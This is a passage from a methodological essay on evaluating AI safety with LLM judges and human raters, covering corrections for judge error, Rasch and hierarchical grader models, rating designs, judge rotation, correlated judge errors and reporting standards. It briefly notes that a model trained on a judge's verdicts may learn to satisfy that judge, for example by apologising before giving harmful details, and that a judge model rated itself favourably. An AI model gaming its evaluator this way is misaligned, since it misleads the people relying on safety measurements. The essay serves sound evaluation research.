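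The judges in these examples were poor, and dividing by J enlarges a false gap less when the judge is better. With the error rates in *SARSteer*, J is 0.85, so a false gap would grow by only 18%. But those error rates may not apply to other responses. If the same judge flagged 10% of the responses in another test, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be −4.4%. A result that far below zero usually means the judge has a lower false-alarm rate in the new test than in the labelled sample.

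*SARSteer* argues that because the judge mostly errs by flagging safe responses as unsafe, the reported attack success rates are upper bounds and the defence's benefit is, if anything, underestimated. That is right if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence. If the judge raises more false alarms about the undefended model, the benefit could be overestimated. The paper reports the judge's errors for all conditions combined, so readers can't check whether the rates differ.

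*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the judge's rate by the judge's precision. This ignores harm the judge missed, so it gives only the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity.

### Estimating each rater's severity

If several people or judges share the rating, an evaluator can estimate how strict each one is and remove the difference. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. On a harm scale where higher scores are worse, it says that

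$$\ln\frac{P_{mir}(k)}{P_{mir}(k-1)} = \theta_m + \beta_i + \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $r$ gives model $m$'s response to item $i$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_m$ is how harmful the model's responses are, $\beta_i$ is how much harm the item draws out, $\rho_r$ is the rater's strictness, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to reach score $k$. (Essay researchers usually subtract the rater term, because their strict raters give lower scores.)

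Suppose Judge 1 flags 10% of model A's responses and Judge 2 flags 43% of model B's. If Judge 2's odds of flagging the same response are three times Judge 1's, their $\rho$ values differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Subtracting 1.1 from model B's log-odds gives a rate of 20% on Judge 1's scale, which reduces the gap between the models from 33 percentage points to 10.

The evaluator can't learn that 1.1 from these ratings alone. Adding 1.1 to Judge 2's strictness and subtracting it from model B's harmfulness predicts exactly the same scores, so a strict judge explains the data as well as a harmful model does. To separate the two, the evaluator needs a link between the judges, such as a set of responses that both score. Without a link, a Bayesian version of the statistical model will still produce an answer, but it will come from the evaluator's prior assumptions.

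Sunkavalli tested a simpler adjustment that used human-scored "anchor" essays to put each judge's scores on the human scale. The adjustment reduced the false 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.1 points. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Using 30 to 100 anchor essays was enough to get most of the possible improvement. The adjustment corrected for each judge's average strictness, but not for its disagreements about particular essays.

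The basic Rasch model has a similar limit, because it assumes that a rater is equally strict on every model. Suppose Judge 1 flags 10% of model A's responses and 20% of model B's, while Judge 2 flags 25% of both. If both judges rate the same number of responses from each model, the fitted Rasch model predicts a gap between A and B of about four points for Judge 1 and six for Judge 2, when the actual gaps are ten and zero. This disagreement shows up only as poor fit, so an evaluator who reads just the corrected model scores will miss it.

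### Hierarchical models of graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends a family of Bayesian regressions that evaluate the AI systems and the graders at the same time. One version includes this interaction by giving every combination of grader and AI system its own term, so an evaluator can see whether an AI grader favours responses from its own model family.

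Another version is hierarchical. It treats each grader's strictness as a draw from a distribution for that type of grader, human or automated:

$$\rho_r \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_{\text{type}}, \sigma^2_{\text{type}})$$

Partial pooling pulls uncertain estimates for individual graders towards the average for their type. If graders of one type have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new grader with few ratings seems to be 1.0 above average with a standard error of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the average, to 0.5. The estimate for a grader with thousands of ratings would hardly move.

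In one simulation, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement among the graders. Removing each grader's average strictness raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being stricter than others.

All their examples use simulated data, so they show that the models can recover a known pattern, but not how large these effects are in real safety tests. With only three graders of each type, as in one example, the estimated spread between graders will depend heavily on the prior. An interaction term can show that two judges find different gaps, but not which gap is right.

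### Errors in the human labels

Human labels are the usual check on a judge's accuracy, and Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both treat them as the truth. Suppose a perfect judge reports the true harmful-response rate of 10%, but the human labellers have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, so they label 13.5% of responses harmful. Measured against their labels, the judge seems to have a sensitivity of only 0.67, and either correction changes its accurate 10% to 13.5%.

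Training the labellers may not prevent rater error. Hardy (2025, *All that Glitters*) studied ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 people who had passed a certification exam and attended regular calibration meetings. For the four aspects of teaching Hardy focused on, generalizability coefficients were only 0.09 to 0.15. Some automated raters looked better than humans on the usual agreement measures, but further checks found spurious correlations and racial biases in the ratings.

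Hardy uses a hierarchical rater model, which treats the true score as unknown and estimates how well each rater detects it. This can reduce the influence of a careless rater. But the model assumes that there is one true score. If most raters make the same mistake, the model's estimate of that score will tend to reproduce it.

When labellers disagree about what counts as safe, corrected ratings reflect the standard of whoever supplied the labels used for the correction. Psychiatrists A and C, for example, disagreed about whether a response needs an explicit disclaimer. An evaluator who calibrated a judge once on A's labels and once on C's could get two different safety gaps between the same models, each correct by one psychiatrist's standard.

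## Which rating designs support a reported effect size?

An evaluator who plans the ratings well has much less to correct afterwards. The right plan depends on which difference the evaluator wants to report. Most published safety effects are differences between two models, between one model before and after a safety intervention, or across a series of releases.

### Two models at one time

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and an evaluator has five LLM judges from outside both model families. The evaluator shuffles the prompts and assigns a different 200 to each judge. Each judge scores both models' responses to its prompts, one at a time, in random order and without model names. Because each judge scores both models on the same prompts, each judge's severity cancels out of the difference between the models' average scores.

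Splitting the prompts among five judges takes 2,000 judge calls, the same as having one judge score everything, but it produces five separate estimates of the gap. If they are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percentage points, the average is 5 and the standard error is 1.0 (their standard deviation, 2.24, divided by √5). With only five estimates, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 2.2 to 7.8 points. This interval accounts for differences between the judges and between the prompts they scored.

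The evaluator can find out how much of the variation comes from the judges by having all five score both responses to the same 100 prompts. This adds 800 calls, while scoring every response with all five judges would take 10,000.

The evaluator can then report that B's harmful-response rate is 5 points higher than A's under a typical judge. The evaluator can't claim from these data that 3% of A's responses are harmful, because the judges' severity doesn't cancel out of a single model's rate. Supporting that claim requires human labels for a random sample of A's responses. Labeling responses from both models would also show whether the judges make different errors on each.

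Human raters can follow the same plan. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested it on nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and calculated how often a repeat study would agree with the direction of every significant difference in the original. For English–German, such agreement was about twice as likely when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned translations freely. Giving each translator the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though usually less.

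### One model before and after an intervention

Developers often score the old version months before the new one exists. Reusing those scores is risky because the raters may have changed since then. A safer design is to mix both versions' responses and have the same rater score both answers to each prompt, without knowing which version wrote which.

Pairing the answers also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a judge flags 100 of the old version's 1,000 responses and 60 of the new version's. On 60 prompts, the judge flags only the old response, and on 20 it flags only the new one. The drop is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. If the two versions had answered different prompts, it would have been 1.2. (Neither figure allows for the choice of judge, which still requires several judges.)

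If the developer used a judge's verdicts to train the new version, a different judge should rate the result. Training may have taught the model to satisfy the original judge, for example by apologising before it gives harmful details. A safety intervention can also unintentionally change a model's style, so the human labels should cover both the old and new versions.

This design measures the change between two particular versions. If the update also included other changes, such as new training data, the developer can attribute the drop to the intervention only by comparing the new version with one that had the same update without the intervention. To show that the technique works in general, the developer would have to test it on several models or training runs, no matter how many people rate the responses.

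### A series of releases

To measure a trend across releases, the evaluator keeps a private set of prompts, gives them to every release and stores all the responses. The same judge scores the responses to a given prompt for every release. Each new batch also includes a random sample of stored responses, with no dates or version names, to check whether the judges still score them as they did.

When a provider withdraws a judge, the replacement takes over that judge's prompts and rescores the stored responses to them. If the prompts are split evenly among five judges, the replacement rescores a fifth of the archive. For eight releases and 1,000 prompts, that is 1,600 calls, which would cost about $7 at the price Sunkavalli paid for marking essays. Long agent transcripts would cost more.

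Rescoring a fifth of the archive with human raters may be too expensive. The evaluator can instead adjust for the difference between the old and new raters using a sample that both have scored. If each adjustment has an independent standard error of 1 point, the adjustments together contribute a standard error of 2 points to a comparison across four changes of rater.

An adjustment from one test may not work on another. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of their five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental health support. The shared sample therefore has to come from the test whose trend the evaluator is reporting.

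The evaluator can then report how much the rate changed between any two releases. As with two models, estimating the rate in any one release requires human labels. A few human labels from each release also help detect whether the judge responds differently as the models' style changes, which rescoring alone would miss.

### More items or more raters per item?

A second rating of the same response uses up money that could have paid for a new prompt. Researchers seem to disagree about which is better:

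- Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item. Studies with one rating for each document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for half as many documents.
- Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 per item could work better than fewer.
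- Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best number for one measure on the DICES conversations was 40 if they ignored the raters' individual habits, and 100 if they modelled them.

Much of the conflict comes from the researchers measuring different things. Riley and colleagues compared the average scores of translation systems, which is similar to comparing two chatbots' average harm scores. The other two groups asked which of two models better reproduces human ratings, which is closer to choosing between two LLM judges than between two chatbots. In their simulations, model A's ratings come from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's contain deliberate errors.

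A single rating is a poor guide to how people in general would rate a response. Suppose 30% of people would flag each response in a set, judge A flags each one 30% of the time, and judge B flags each one 50% of the time. If the evaluator collects one human rating and one verdict from each judge per response, A disagrees with the human 42% of the time and B 50%, so A looks almost as bad as B even though its flagging rate is the same as people's. With 100 ratings per response from humans and from each judge, A's flagging rate is typically about 5 points from the human rate and B's about 20.

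With 1,000 ratings from each source, the difference between the judges' errors is about 3.6 standard errors for 1,000 responses with one rating each, and about 6 for ten responses with 100 ratings each. Those figures assume that all the responses are alike, but ten real responses would be a very poor sample of what a chatbot does.

If the evaluator only wants to know how often each judge flags a response, the extra ratings per response bring no such advantage. Errors in single ratings go both ways and average out over many responses. They don't average out when the evaluator measures how much the judges disagree on each response, because an error in either direction usually adds to the disagreement.

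The increase from 40 to 100 raters has a different cause. Pandita and colleagues first simulated studies with different raters for every conversation, so a strict rater affected only one conversation. They then kept the same raters throughout, so each rater's habits affected every conversation, and only adding raters could reduce that effect.

The figure of 100 ratings per conversation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. It was the largest number they tried, and at that number a budget of 1,000 ratings covered only ten conversations. When they instead measured how often a model's majority vote matched the human one, the best number was 40, with or without rater habits. On a set of social media comments, the best number for that measure was one rating per comment. Using a separate group of raters for each batch of comments raised the budget needed for that measure from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

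Riley and colleagues' advice is also limited because their simulated studies always drew from the same three translators for each document. The results therefore show how stable a ranking is with that pool of translators. The ranking could differ more in a study with new translators, and adding documents wouldn't reduce that difference.

Evaluators also have a choice that the phrase "raters per item" hides, because a study can have many raters even if each response gets only one rating. The following table uses the variance components from the invented study of ten systems (10 for system by item, 2 for system by judge and 40 for the residual). Each plan uses 400 ratings per system, and the same judge or judges score every system on a given item:

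| Plan | Items | Ratings per item | Standard error of a gap, for these judges only | Standard error of a gap, for judges in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 400 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| Four judges score everything | 100 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Four judges split the items | 400 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Twenty judges split the items | 400 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Riley and colleagues found that more items are better when a claim is only about the judges in the study. For a claim about judges in general, the number of judges matters most. In both cases, splitting the items among the judges is at least as good as having every judge score every item.

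To measure a gap between models, one rating per response is usually enough, with the work divided among as many raters as practical. Repeated ratings are worth paying for when the evaluator needs a reliable label for each response, for example to check a judge or decide which responses to block.

### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called CyclicJudge. The evaluator shuffles the scenarios and assigns the judges in a repeating order, so each judge does an equal share of the scoring. A benchmark's prompts are often sorted by topic, so without shuffling, one judge could get most of the prompts about weapons.

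They compared it with two other ways of spending $B$ judge calls on each of $n$ scenarios. Let $\sigma^2_\beta$ be the variance between a model's responses to the same scenario, $\sigma^2_\gamma$ the variance between the judges, and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ the remaining noise. With a panel of $K$ judges, the variance of a model's score, leaving out the choice of scenarios, is

$$\text{all judges score each response:}\quad \frac{K\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$$

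$$\text{a random judge for each response:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$$

$$\text{judges in rotation:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$$

Having every judge score each response removes the effect of differences between judges, but the same budget covers fewer responses. Picking judges at random allows more responses, but some judges will by chance score more than others. Rotating the judges avoids both problems. On MT-Bench, with five calls per scenario, rotation gave 27% to 40% lower variance than random selection.

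Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each plan put a different model first from the full panel:

| Plan, with five calls per scenario | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five responses | 33% |
| All five judges score one response | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation score five responses | 20% |

Most of the improvement came from using more than one judge. On MindEval, a single judge put the wrong model first 20% of the time, while all three plans with several judges always put the right model first.

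Rotation recovers only the panel's average rating, so the choice of panel still matters. This panel included the models under test, and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it judged itself, though it came last in the panel's ranking.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The benefit of adding judges depends on how independent their errors are. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$, then $k$ judges are worth only

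$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges count as 9/5, or 1.8. Even an unlimited number would count as only 2, because the formula approaches $1/r$.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured these correlations on different tasks:

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Independent judges they are worth | Most that any number could be worth |
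|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |

The nine judges were all wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none.

Choosing judges from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same mistakes. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, so an evaluator who picks the best model from each company may still end up with judges that make similar mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed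 didn't eliminate shared errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median verdict of several judges with the most accurate single judge on seven sets of ratings, and the median was never clearly better. This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because the researchers used the correct labels to identify the best judge. An evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge to pick, and using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

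These correlations describe errors on individual verdicts, so they don't directly measure the error in a gap between models. If every judge misreads the same difficult prompts in the same way for both models, those errors cancel. Shared errors distort the gap when all the judges are too lenient towards one model, perhaps because they all like its style.

A generalizability study can't detect reactions that the judges share. Suppose the judges' reactions to particular systems have a variance of 2, as in the invented study, but a correlation of 0.5. The study would measure only the half of this variance on which the judges differ, and the shared half would appear as real differences between systems. With four judges, the evaluator would calculate an error variance from the judges of 1/4, or 0.25, when it is really 1 + 1/4, or 1.25.

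Human labels can reveal errors that the judges share if the sample includes responses that every judge passed. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual claims. When several judges without reference material accept a claim and the risk of a shared mistake is high, it checks the claim against evidence. A safety evaluator could likewise ask a chemist to read some of the chemistry answers that every judge rated harmless.

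### What does a larger panel cost?

Messing used the AILuminate ratings to project the precision of 360 possible designs. Using three judging prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and improve precision by only a few per cent more. Repeated calls to the same judge are a poor use of money.

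The 49% reduction applies to the average score over four models, which includes the judges' severity, so it could differ for a gap between two models. Nine times the budget could also buy nine times as many prompts, which would cut the error from sampling prompts by two thirds. At the original cost, trading some items for more judges reduces the standard error by only 9%. These projections don't include rotation, which adds judges without more calls.

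A small pilot can help decide how to spend a rating budget. On ratings of political ideology, Messing compared a full run of 54,000 calls, costing $75, with a pilot of 4,050 calls, costing $16. The pilot used 30 items, three judging prompts, three judges, three temperatures and five repeats. Judges either chose between two responses or gave scores from 1 to 5, and the pilot correctly identified the largest source of variance for both methods. Its estimate of the full design's variance was within 6% for the choices but about 26% too low for the scores. The pilot was a subset of the full run, so a separate pilot would probably have done somewhat worse.

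In the same data, using one judge instead of three increased the variance by 23% for 1-to-5 scores and by 101% for choices between two responses. An evaluator who changes the scoring method therefore needs a new pilot.

### How does current practice compare?

Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks, four of which (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AILuminate) use LLM judges. Four of the ten reported intervals that account for the choice of items, but none reported intervals that account for the choice of judge. The first version of AILuminate used several evaluators and came with a method for calculating bounds from their error rates, but its public leaderboard showed only a grade.

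Some developers use even narrower intervals, which cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. OpenAI did this in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 and warned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing found a clear example in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well AI agents use a computer's command line. The published intervals, which also cover only reruns, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but they make a one-place lead weak evidence.)

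NIST AI 800-3, the 2026 guidance by Keller and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. According to Messing, it doesn't include a component for prompt wording or a way to project the precision of other designs. Two components are reasonable for tests with an answer key, but a safety test also needs terms for the judges and for the interaction between judges and models.

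In their recent system cards, Anthropic advises using its audit scores mainly to compare models, and OpenAI warns that its graders change over time. Both statements help readers avoid misjudging severity. To know how far to trust the 1.67-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, a reader would also need the gap under a second judge and the first judge's error rates on each model.

Readers also need to know how many versions the developer tried. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch and published only the highest score. Messing estimates that choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 points to a model's rating with the human votes in the sample. The increase would be 56 points with one LLM judge and one prompt, and 32 points with an average over three judges and five prompts.

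### What to report beside an effect size

Messing's minimum for any published evaluation is the exact prompts, the model versions, the temperature and the number of repeats. A safety effect needs some further information about the raters:

- The gap and its 95% interval, with a statement of whether the interval allows for the choice of prompts, responses and raters.
- Who rated which responses, how the evaluator assigned them, and what the raters knew about the models.
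- The gap according to each rater, or each group of raters with a shared standard.
- Each rater's flagging rate for each model, and the raw counts of agreement and disagreement on the responses that several raters scored.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the number of human labels and how the evaluator chose the responses to label.
- Every judge and prompt the evaluator tried, and whether the choice came before the results.
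- For a trend, the date of every change of rater and the scores that the old and new raters gave to the same responses.

Most of these details can go in an appendix. The main result fits in two sentences: "Model B's harmful-response rate was 5 percentage points higher than model A's (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8, allowing for the choice of prompts and judges). The gap ranged from 2 to 8 points across the five judges."
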